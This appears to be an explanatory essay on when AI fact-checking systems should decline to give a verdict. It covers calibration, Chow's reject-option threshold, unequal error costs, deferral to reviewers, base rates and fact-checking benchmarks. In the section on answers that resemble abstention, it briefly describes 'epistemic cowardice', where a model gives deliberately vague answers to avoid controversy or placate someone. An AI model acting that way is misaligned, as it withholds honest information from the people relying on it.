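# When AI systems should decline to rule on whether a claim is true

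## What it means to decline a verdict

People ask AI systems every day whether claims are true, such as a rumour about a local business or a figure in a report. A system can answer "true" or "false", or decline to rule. Declining is right when nothing available to the system shows whether the claim is true. Researchers study how often large language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text in response to a prompt) decline in such cases and how often they guess.

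Suppose an AI system is asked to rule on an invented claim that Ashcombe Town Council paid its paving contractor twice for the same invoice in March. If the system has the council's bank statements and they show two transfers against one invoice number, the answer is "true". If the statements are complete and show a single transfer, the answer is "false". If the council has published nothing for March and the system can reach no records, the answer is "I can't tell". The council either paid twice or did not, whatever the system can see, so "I can't tell" describes the system's position rather than a third possibility about the payments.

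A **verdict** is a ruling that a claim is true or false (fact-checking datasets label the two "supported" and "refuted"). **Abstention**, or declining, means giving no verdict because the evidence or the system's knowledge does not justify one. **Confidence** is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its verdict is correct. If the system can see the two transfers, its confidence might be 0.97, with the remaining 0.03 allowing for a misread invoice number or a forged statement. **Calibration** is how closely confidence matches results. If a system gives 200 verdicts at a confidence of 0.8 and 160 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 120 are correct, it is overconfident. A single verdict shows nothing about calibration, since even a well-calibrated system is wrong in a fifth of the verdicts it gives at 0.8.

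A system can be highly confident without evidence about the particular case. Councils rarely pay an invoice twice, so a system with no records from Ashcombe might still put the chance that the claim is false at 0.95. It would lack **evidence sufficiency**, meaning evidence that settles the claim if read correctly. Whether 0.95 is enough for a verdict anyway depends partly on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. Philosophers discuss the same puzzle using lotteries. In *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, McGrath asks whether someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 may believe that the ticket will lose, or should suspend judgment. The answer is not obvious, even though the chance of losing is 0.9999.

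A system that answers without a basis often produces a **hallucination**, a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. In a summary of the work, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. That is correct, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that outputs only "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would have zero **coverage**, which is the share of claims on which a system gives a verdict.

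### Answers that resemble abstention

Judging a claim false is a verdict, and it needs evidence just as judging it true does. The sentence "there is no evidence that the council paid twice" may or may not reflect such evidence. If someone has checked the complete bank statements and found only one transfer, that is good evidence that there was no second payment. If nobody could open the statements, the sentence is still accurate, but it gives no reason to answer "false".

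**Refusal** means not answering for reasons of policy or safety, whatever the evidence shows. If the council instructs its own chatbot not to discuss payments to suppliers, the chatbot will refuse a resident's question about them even when both transfers are on file. The resident learns nothing about the evidence from the refusal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, permits businesses that build on Claude to give such instructions.

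Research usage is looser. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, treat refusals over potential harm as one form of abstention. Their framework has three scores between 0 and 1 for a query x and a possible response y:

- a(x), how far anyone can answer the query;
- c(x, y), the model's confidence in the response;
- h(x, y), how well the query and response accord with human values.

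The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. Otherwise, it combines the scores using a rule the designer chooses, such as a weighted average or a cut-off. Removing h from the formula leaves abstention in the narrow sense. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, makes a similar distinction. It sets aside refusals based on policy, safety or copyright and focuses on questions without a definitive answer. The narrow sense suits factual claims better because more evidence can end an abstention, while a refusal lasts until the policy changes.

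Hedging is harder to classify. "Probably true" is a weak verdict, because it commits the system to a probability above one half and anyone can check a batch of such answers against the facts. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention, and Wen and colleagues use "partial abstention" for a reply that disclaims an answer and then offers a tentative one. Published abstention rates therefore depend on which hedges the researchers counted. Some hedges carry no information. Anthropic uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone.

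Asking for clarification postpones the ruling. If the resident had written only that the council "paid the contractor twice in March", the words could describe a duplicate payment or two ordinary instalments. A system with the statements could rule on either reading once the resident said which was meant. The question is worth asking only when the resident has the missing information. Clarifying "twice" would not help if the ruling depended on accounts that the council has not published.

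### Suspended judgment

Philosophers treat suspended judgment as a third attitude alongside belief and disbelief. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the second or third century, described three possible outcomes of an inquiry: the inquirer finds the answer, denies that anyone can find it, or finds the reasons on both sides balanced so far and keeps looking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014). Suspension belongs with the third outcome. It requires some thought about the question, so someone who has never heard of Ashcombe has no belief about its payments but is not suspending judgment about them. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that even thought is not enough. She imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother sat on the jury at a bank-robbery trial in 1970. One sees that there is no evidence to go on and settles on being undecided. The other starts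 to think, takes a phone call and drops the subject. Neither has a belief, but only the first has suspended judgment. On this account, a person may lean towards one answer and still suspend judgment.

McGrath agrees that lacking a belief is not enough for suspending judgment, since coffee cups have no beliefs. He argues that middling confidence is not enough either, because a person might have 0.4 confidence that a neighbour's middle name is Alfred without ever having considered the question. McGrath and Friedman disagree about whether suspending judgment involves wanting an answer. McGrath thinks someone can set a question aside until better evidence arrives and even stop being curious about it. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, replies that suspension resembles curiosity, which can persist while a person investigates nothing. Part of this applies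 to AI systems even if they have no attitudes. A timeout or a blank reply is not an abstention, although it leaves a claim without a verdict, as the plumber's call did. Wen and colleagues similarly class ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions.

### Four reasons for lacking a verdict

The most hopeful case is when **the evidence exists but the system lacks it**. Ashcombe's statements may be in a file on the council's website that the system has not opened. This case also includes questions about events after a model's training, which Kirichenko and colleagues call "stale" because the answers in the training data may be out of date. Searching can fix this if the records are open to search, but someone with access has to supply any that the council keeps private.

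Sometimes **nobody has the evidence**, for example because a flood destroyed the only records or because the claim concerns the future. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, give the example of asking who won the 2030 football World Cup. No search can find the answer in either case, but a search may find evidence that the answer is unavailable, such as an auditor's note that the records are gone. The system can then report that nobody knows, rather than only that it found nothing. Xie and colleagues observed that models abstained substantially more often when negative evidence appeared directly in their search results.

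**The evidence may conflict.** The council's statements show one transfer and the contractor's books show two receipts. More searching helps if it explains the discrepancy, for example by finding a payment from the county that the contractor's clerk entered under the wrong name. Ten news articles that all quote the contractor don't help, because they repeat one side's evidence. A system that counts them as ten independent sources will reach a verdict that the evidence doesn't support.

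Finally, **the claim may be too vague or rest on a false premise**. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, a system cannot know whether they mean the country or the American state. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The system would have to get the weight from the owner because it isn't on the web. Claims that depend on personal viewpoint, such as that the council is generous to its contractors, are similarly hard to rule on because people can agree on every payment and still disagree about whether the council is generous.

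Claims with false premises need different handling. "The council has recovered the second payment" assumes that there was one. If the statements show a single transfer, a bare "false" would suggest that the contractor still has the money. The system should decline to rule on the claim as worded and rule on the premise instead, saying that there was no second payment. Searching can expose a false premise, but it cannot answer a question that depends on one, such as Xie and colleagues' example of how many eggs tigers lay.

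Searching where no answer exists also carries a risk. Xie and colleagues put 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, to nine language models with and without a search tool. They drew the two halves from similar topics and controlled for length, so that a model could not easily tell them apart on the surface. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The rate of correct abstention on the others fell:

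| Why the question had no answer | Correct abstention without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the drop. Its overall rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while none of the other eight lost more than six points and one gained slightly. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, and a further test is more informative. When the researchers raised the number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but its correct abstentions kept falling. A system that searches again whenever it lacks information needs some way to recognise when no search will supply it.

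### How developers train a language model

How readily a model declines to give a verdict depends heavily on its training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict text well, typically one word or word fragment at a time, across a very large collection of documents that includes errors and half-truths. In post-training, they refine the model, usually first on examples of good answers and then with rewards. For the rewards, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, including answers such as "I can't tell," and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

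## When a likely answer is worth giving

A system that is 95% confident that Ashcombe's council did not pay twice will probably be right if it answers "false" to the claim that it did, even if it has seen no records. Whether it should give that answer depends on how the harm of a wrong verdict compares with the benefit of a correct one. Engineers worked out how to calculate this tradeoff decades before language models existed.

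The problem arose with machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). The machines passed a magnetic-ink character under a read head and matched the electrical signal to one of a fixed set of characters. Worn print and circuit noise made some signals ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character. Each outcome had a loss, which was smallest for a correct reading, larger for a rejection and largest for a misreading. For each signal, the machine calculated the average loss from naming each possible character and from naming none, then chose the option with the smallest. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates a machine's error rate to the share of characters it rejects. Machine-learning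 researchers still call the option to abstain a "reject option".

### Deriving the threshold

The **error penalty**, L, is what a wrong verdict costs when a correct one earns 1 and abstention earns 0. If the system's confidence p is accurate, a verdict earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstention earns 0, so a verdict is worth giving only if this figure is above 0, which means

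p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the **threshold**, t. If L is 3, t is 0.75. At a confidence of 0.7, a verdict earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the system should decline even though it would be right seven times in ten. At 0.9, a verdict earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so the system should answer.

Most researchers write the rule with losses instead of points. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) sets the loss at 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for declining. Chow's rule is then to decline when the most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. To convert points into these losses, subtract each score from 1 and divide by 1 + L. A correct answer becomes 0, a wrong one becomes 1 and declining becomes 1/(1 + L), which is c. The conversion keeps the options in the same order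 of preference, and 1 − c is the same threshold as before, L/(1 + L). Under both forms, the system declines when the probability is exactly at the threshold, where answering and declining are worth the same.

The last column of this table applies the rule to the answer "false" about Ashcombe, at a confidence of 0.95:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Chow's c | Average score of "false" at 0.95 |
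|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.00 |

The system should give a likely answer to a resident who wants to settle an argument, because a wrong answer would do little harm. Given the same evidence, it should decline to answer an auditor who would close an inquiry because of the answer, since a wrong answer might do 99 times as much harm as a correct one would do good.

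As L grows, t approaches 1 but never reaches it. Chow also described the limiting case, an error-free machine that identifies a character only when no other character could have produced the signal. With clean print and well-designed numerals, such a machine might reject almost nothing. But the evidence for a claim about the world rarely rules out every alternative. Even when two transfers are on file, someone might have forged the statement, so a system that required such certainty would hardly ever give a verdict.

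### Why true/false claims are different

A question with many possible answers can leave a system with no good guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday, a blind guess had about one chance in 365 of being right. With L = 1, such a guess scores about −0.99 on average, so declining is better. A true/false claim has only two possible answers, so the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5.

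The threshold at L = 1 is exactly 0.5. A system that knows nothing about a claim can pick a side at random and score 0 on average, the same as for declining, and any slight lean makes a verdict the better choice. Similarly, a student who guesses on a true/false test loses nothing on average if the examiner takes off a mark for each wrong answer, so the penalty may not discourage guessing as intended. Declining can score better than giving a verdict only if a wrong verdict loses more than a correct one gains. Charoenphakdee and colleagues ensure this by keeping c below 0.5, which is the same as keeping L above 1.

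Here p is the probability that the claim is true. Under the rule, the system answers "true" when p is above 1 − c, answers "false" when p is below c, and declines in between. At L = 3 it declines when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and at L = 9 when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, wrongly saying "true" has cost the same as wrongly saying "false". Suppose someone asks whether last night's rice is safe to eat. A wrong "true" could make the person ill, while a wrong "false" wastes a portion of rice. Let the first mistake cost 9 and the second 1, with a correct verdict still earning 1. If p is the probability that the rice is safe, then

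- "true" earns p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is above 0 when p is above 0.9;
- "false" earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is above 0 when p is below 0.5.

The system should say "true" when p, the probability that the claim is true, is above 0.9, say "false" when p is below 0.5, and decline to rule in between. At p = 0.7, for example, "true" would earn −2 on average and "false" would earn −0.4.

More generally, if the penalty is A for a wrong "true" and B for a wrong "false", the cut-offs are A/(1 + A) and 1/(1 + B). There is a gap between them only if A × B is greater than 1. Declining can therefore still be the best choice when the penalty for one mistake is 1, if the penalty for the other is higher. If the penalty for a wasted portion of rice were only 0.1, A × B would be 0.9 and some verdict would always be worth giving.

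Chow's losses already allowed for such differences. A machine that reads a four as a nine may do more damage than one that reads it as an asterisk, and Chow let the designer weight the two mistakes separately. Lenders have a similar problem when they sort applicants into good and bad risks. In *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, Sousa and Cardoso (2018) describe a solution that uses two classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories). One is trained with a heavy penalty for missing bad risks, and the other with a heavy penalty for turning away good ones. If they agree, the lender can act on their answer. If the first classifies an applicant as a bad risk and the second as a good one, a person reviews the application. Classifiers trained separately can also disagree the other way round, with each giving the answer that its penalty should discourage.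 Sousa and Cardoso prevent this by training the two together so that their boundaries between good and bad risks cannot cross.

### The cost of declining

Someone who asks a question usually loses something by not getting an answer. If declining costs d, abstention earns −d instead of 0, and a verdict is worth giving when p(1 + L) − L is above −d. The threshold becomes

t = (L − d)/(1 + L).

With L = 3 and d = 0.5, the confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.75 to 0.625. A system with a confidence of 0.7 should then answer, because answering scores −0.2 on average and declining scores −0.5. With d = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and declining never scores better on average than giving the likelier answer to a true/false claim. The same is true for any L once d reaches (L − 1)/2.

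In some settings, whether abstaining counts as an error depends on whether there was a good reason to abstain. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies a detector that must decide which of two sources produced a set of samples, some of which an adversary may have altered. If samples were altered, the detector may abstain without it counting as an error. If they were unaltered, abstaining is an error, just as a wrong answer is. A fact-checking system that had the council's complete statements and still said "I can't tell" would have made the same kind of error.

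Declining to answer can do the most harm when someone has to act quickly. Suppose a parent sends a blurred photograph of a berry that a toddler has just swallowed and asks whether it is true that the berry is harmless. A correct answer might score 1, a wrong "true" −99, a wrong "false" −1 (for a needless telephone call), and a bare "I can't tell" −5, because the parent loses time looking elsewhere. "False" never scores below −1, so it is always better than "I can't tell". "True" is the best answer only when the probability that the berry is harmless exceeds about 0.98.

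If the system puts that probability at 0.9, "false" scores −0.8, silence −5 and "true" −9. "False" therefore scores best, even though the system thinks it is probably wrong. The problem comes from treating a verdict as the only way to help. The system could say that it cannot identify the berry and that the parent should call a poison centre now. This gives the parent the urgent advice without saying anything the system doesn't believe, and it avoids most of the harm of declining. A high d is often a reason to say more when declining, rather than to give a verdict.

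### Searching for more evidence

A system that can search may do better to search before deciding whether to answer. Suppose L is 3, declining earns 0, and the system's confidence is 0.7. Without searching, its best option is to decline. Now suppose a search has a 0.6 chance of finding bank statements that would settle the Ashcombe claim either way. If the system finds them, it can give a correct verdict and earn 1. If it doesn't, assume for now that its confidence stays at 0.7, so it declines and earns 0. Searching then earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so it is worthwhile if the time, money and user's patience it takes are worth less than 0.6.

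At a confidence of 0.9, the system can already score 0.6 on average by answering. A search would raise this to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, a gain of only 0.24. In general, if q is the chance that the search settles the claim and V is the best average score available without it, the gain is q(1 − V). If a flood destroyed the only records, q is 0, so looking for them isn't justified however high the stakes are.

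Most searches return something less decisive than a bank statement, and such a result is useful only if it could change what the system does. Suppose the system's confidence is 0.7 and the only article it might find would move that confidence to 0.74 or 0.66. Both are below the threshold of 0.75, so the system would decline either way, and reading the article has no value for this decision.

A system can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop searching. Suppose there is an even chance that the statements are online, and that each new search would find them 60% of the time if they were. The first search has a 0.3 chance of success. If it fails, the statements are less likely to be online, so the second search has a chance of about 0.17 and, if that fails too, the third has a chance of about 0.08. If each search lowers the system's score by 0.1 and declining scores 0, the system should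 give up after two failures. Lowering its estimate of q after each failure gives the system a reason to stop before it makes the kind of extra searches that reduced correct abstentions in Xie and colleagues' test of o4-mini.

### Passing the claim to a person

The system can also hand the claim to an expert. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that this saves time because experts check only the cases where the machine's prediction is uncertain, instead of every case. Training a system to choose between answering and handing over is called "learning to defer".

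Deferral pays only if the person does better on the claims that the system hands over. A reviewer's overall record is a poor guide to this, since those claims tend to be the hard ones. Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of all claims but only 70% of the hard ones. The system passes on 100 hard claims, on which its own verdicts would be right 60% of the time. With L = 3, the totals are:

| What happens to the 100 claims | Correct | Wrong | Total score |
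|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives verdicts | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| The reviewer must rule on every claim | 70 | 30 | −20 |
| The system declines them all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reviewer rules on 40 and declines 60 | 38 | 2 | 32 |

The reviewer does better than the system, but requiring the reviewer to rule on every claim is still worse than giving no verdicts. Deferring to the reviewer becomes worthwhile when the reviewer may also decline, provided the reviewer's time is counted as less than 32 points in total, or 0.32 per claim.

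Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, expresses the point about the second decider mathematically. In the standard form of Chow's rule, a system declines when the expected loss from its answer reaches a fixed penalty c. Soen also considers a version in which handing over a case adds the second decider's expected loss to c. That decider is ideal in that it knows the true probabilities, but it can still have some expected loss because the information about a case may not determine the answer.

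An imperfect human reviewer may still have information that the system lacks. The council's finance officer can open accounts that are not on the web, so passing the Ashcombe claim to them could settle it. Passing it to a reviewer who sees only the same search results would help much less. If the records no longer exist, neither person can supply them.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Everything above assumes that a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. Chow's proof that the rule is optimal requires the true probabilities, and he conceded in 1957 that realistic figures for the noise were usually hard to get. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) consider a classifier that overrates its chance of being right about one of two overlapping categories and underrates it about the other. A single threshold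 then accepts some cases it should reject and rejects others it should accept. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category. Suppose that, at a stated confidence of 0.8, a fact-checking system's "true" verdicts are right 65% of the time and its "false" verdicts 85%. With L = 3, the "true" verdicts score −0.4 on average and the "false" verdicts 0.4. A single threshold would either keep both groups or drop both, but thresholds of 0.85 for "true" and 0.75 for "false" drop the "true" verdicts and keep the "false" ones.

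Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers to sort 5,820 pixels into five types of ground, such as sugar beet and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one when the classifiers rejected up to 20% of the pixels. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy. This favors separate thresholds, since a single threshold is the case in which all five are equal. Their theoretical argument does not depend on this test. Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, also found Chow's rule unsuitable when the probability estimates were unreliable.

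The objection is serious, but the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, if c is 0.2, the system only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. They use this to train classifiers to predict which side of the cut-off a case falls on without estimating the probability. This makes the task easier, but the classifiers can still put a case on the wrong side.

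If a misjudged probability puts the system on the wrong side of the threshold, the system loses, on average, (1 + L) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. With L = 3, a system that answers at an estimated 0.77 when the true figure is 0.73 loses 0.08. If it answers at an estimated 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5, it loses 1. High penalties leave less room for error. With L = 99, a system that answers at an estimated 0.995 when the true figure is 0.97 loses 2, although its estimate was off by only 0.025.

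A system's own confidence figures are not enough to show that it is safe. In a 1972 paper, Fukunaga and Kessell estimated a classifier's error rate from the probabilities it assigned to unlabelled samples. The estimate was too low when they had to estimate the classifier's parameters from limited data. Developers need to check a model's confidence against known answers before they apply a threshold to it, whether that confidence comes from the model's internal probabilities or its own statements.

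### When users' costs differ

People seldom tell a system how much a mistake would harm them, but any threshold the designer picks implies a penalty for error. Rearranging the formula gives that penalty as L = t/(1 − t), so a system that answers only above 0.8 behaves as if an error were four times as bad as a correct verdict is good. A system that always answers true/false claims behaves as if an error were no worse than a correct verdict is good, unless declining also carries a penalty.

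A designer who cannot put a figure on the costs may find it easier to limit how often the system declines. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that lets the designer set one limit for positive cases and another for negative ones, based for example on how many cases the available staff can review. The method starts by declining to classify a very wide band of cases, then narrows the band until both limits are met. The paper compares it with an older method that limits only the overall share of cases declined. On a dataset in which about 8% of the cases were positive, the older method, with an overall limit of 10%, declined to classify 30% of the positive cases. The new one, with a limit of 10% for each group, declined 9% of them. In fact-checking, a system could similarly stay within an overall limit while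 often declining to rule on the few claims that are true. Such limits still involve a judgement about costs, but they express it in terms that a manager can check.

A wrong answer also harms some users more than others. Suppose a system is 85% confident that a museum is open on Mondays. Someone passing the door loses little if the answer is wrong, so let L be 1. For a teacher about to book a coach for forty pupils, let L be 19. The answer "true" then scores 0.7 on average for the passer-by and −2 for the teacher. Any single threshold would either withhold a useful answer from the passer-by or give the teacher one that is too risky.

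The system can avoid this by estimating the probability once and then separately choosing a threshold for answering based on what the user has said, much as test designers can state the penalty for errors in the question. The teacher's mention of a coach shows that a mistake would be expensive. If the stakes are unclear and could change the answer, the system can ask about them. It can also say that the museum is probably open (about an 85% chance) and let the user decide. Giving the probability works only if the figure is well calibrated and the user doesn't treat "probably" as "yes".

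Sometimes a system has to give everyone the same answer, as when it attaches a label to a public post. If a correct verdict is worth the same to each reader, the system should use the average of the readers' penalties. With equal numbers of passers-by and teachers, the average is 10 and the threshold is about 0.91, so the system should not label the museum claim "true" at 0.85. If only one reader in ten were a teacher, the average would be 2.8 and the threshold about 0.74, so the label would be worth giving despite the loss to the teachers.

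## Whether the evidence settles the claim

The threshold rule compares a probability with how bad a mistake would be, regardless of where the probability came from. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen describes a case where the source seems to matter. There are 1,000 people in the seats at a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify who paid and who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the admission money. The probability that this person didn't pay is 0.501, and a civil court normally finds for the side that is more likely to be right. Yet Cohen, returning to the case in 1981, wrote that "our intuitions of justice revolt" against a judgment for the organisers.

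Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 had paid, the probability that a given spectator hadn't paid would be 0.99, but the organisers could win the same case against every spectator, including the 10 who paid. Suppose instead that a steward who is right about such things 95% of the time reports seeing one person climb the fence. In Cohen's original crowd, the report raises the probability that this person didn't pay to about 0.95. Most people would rather rely on the steward than on the head count, although 0.95 is lower than 0.99. If the spectator had paid, the steward would probably have reported something different, but the head count would have been the same.

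One thing the head count lacks is what the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the "weight" of an argument, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind the probability of its conclusion. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose a system starts with a probability of 0.6 that Ashcombe's council did not pay twice, based only on how often such claims turn out to be false. It then reads the council's minutes and an auditor's letter, which point in opposite directions, and ends at 0.6 again. The threshold rule treats the two estimates alike. But a single document could easily have changed the first one, so a system that has only that estimate has more reason to search before it answers.

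### A checker that always answers "false"

Fact-checking organisations tend to investigate claims that look doubtful, and many of those claims are false, so a program that answered "false" every time would often be right. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested an automated checker on 100 claims that such organisations had investigated, 66 of which were refuted. The checker searched a store of evidence and used what it found to label each claim. It labelled 65 correctly, one fewer than a program that always answered "false" would have.

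That program would also have been wrong about every true claim. If the four labels in the test count equally, the checker that read the evidence scores 57.6% and the constant answer scores 25%. The constant answer's accuracy depends on where the claims come from. For *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) collected 195 short videos, mostly from Chinese social media, and wrote down each one's main claim. About half of the claims were supported and only 20% were refuted, so always answering "false" would have been right a fifth of the time. A claim about Ashcombe belongs to many groups, such as claims sent to fact-checkers, claims about councils and claims about duplicate payments. Each group has its own rate of falsehood, and nothing in the claim shows which rate to use.

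The opposing view is that a well-calibrated base rate (the share of claims of a given kind that are true) is also evidence, and ignoring it leads to mistakes. Suppose a local blog repeats 80% of true rumours and 20% of false ones. If 40% of rumours are true, a rumour on the blog has a 73% chance of being true. If only 10% are true, the chance is 31%. A system that ignores the base rate can't tell these situations apart. And a system that answers "false" with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 will be wrong in 5% of cases, whether that confidence came from a base rate or from bank statements.

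*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) challenges both sides by asking what the statistics in such cases are evidence of. It points out that courts do not start with a defendant and then ask whether that person committed some unspecified act. The question is also useful in fact-checking, where the figure of 66 in 100 is good evidence about which claims fact-checkers choose to investigate but weak evidence about an invoice in Ashcombe.

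Defenders of base rates are right about the probability and about what someone should bet, but Cohen's side is right that a bare verdict suggests more than a probability. A resident who reads "false" will assume that the system found something about the payment. If it found nothing, it can share all the information it has by saying so and giving the base rate separately: "I found no records of this payment, though most claims like it that reach fact-checkers are false." To give a plain verdict, a system should normally need evidence about the particular claim as well as a probability above the threshold. It can make an exception where everyone understands that only the odds are available, as with a lottery ticket.

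### From claim to verdict

Most automated fact-checkers work in four steps. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate them with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France".

1. **Claim.** The system receives a sentence to check, sometimes with its speaker and date.
2. **Retrieval.** A search program looks for passages that share words with the claim, or that have a similar meaning according to a trained model. Many systems combine the two methods.
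3. **Evidence packet.** The system ranks the results and keeps a few. The checker in the study kept at most eight passages.
4. **Verdict.** A language model, known as the judge, reads the claim and the packet and chooses a label. Further rules may then change the label.

Judging the Acme claim requires three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The third doesn't mention Acme or its founder, so a search based on the claim may miss it. The judge would then have two relevant passages but no basis for a verdict.

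Researchers test these systems on claims that people have already labelled. FEVER, a widely used dataset, contains claims based on Wikipedia, labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators wrote questions about each claim and answered them from the web. AVeriTeC's labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", the last of which includes claims that rest on selected facts.

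"Not enough evidence" is the datasets' term for abstention. "Conflicting evidence" doesn't rule the claim true or false either, but the user learns that there is evidence on both sides. The labels describe a claim relative to a body of evidence, so they can change when the evidence does. FEVER's "not enough information" means not enough in Wikipedia, and a newspaper archive might settle the same claim. People also disagree about the boundaries between labels. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that annotators' agreement on verdicts was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

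### When the evidence is silent

A checker should answer "refuted" only if something in the evidence contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, it should answer "not enough evidence". The judge in the Pavlíček studies had instructions to this effect, and the line "Missing proof is not a counterfact" appears in a related prompt.

A source's failure to mention an event is stronger evidence that the event didn't happen if the source would probably have recorded it. Suppose the claim that an event happened starts at a probability of 0.5. If a source would record such an event 99% of the time and doesn't mention it, the probability falls to about 0.01, which is why a complete bank statement can refute a claim about a second payment. If the source would record such an event only 10% of the time, the omission lowers the probability only to about 0.47. Most collections of search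 results are closer to the second case. When the claim is about the evidence itself, such as "no trial has tested this drug", a thorough search that finds no trial directly supports it.

Counting claims as false when the sources don't settle them can badly distort the results. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and used another model to check claims from them against other sources. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 30.5%. A checker with only two labels, "supported" and "false", would have marked nearly a third of the claims false. Ignoring the unverifiable claims would have put the share of true claims above 98%. Neither result would show that the main problem was a lack of evidence.

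*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a checker for scientific claims that applies the rule. A language model splits each claim into conditions that must all hold, and a smaller model scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The checker answers "refuted" if the evidence contradicts any essential condition, "supported" if it supports all of them, and "not enough information" otherwise. A sentence that neither supports nor contradicts a condition counts as missing evidence rather than as weak support.

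### Relevant evidence that isn't sufficient

Chen and colleagues give the example of a genuine flood video whose caption names the wrong city and year. The pictures, narration and caption are all evidence that there was a flood, but a system could gather any amount of such material and still have no evidence about where or when it happened. One local news report might settle both questions, but search programs rank passages by relevance, so they may put another ten descriptions of the flood above that report.

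*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the material supplied with a question as sufficient if it contains what is needed for a plausible, definite answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can apply it when answering real questions. But sufficient material can still be wrong. A forged bank statement would meet the definition, so a system also needs to consider whether its sources are reliable.

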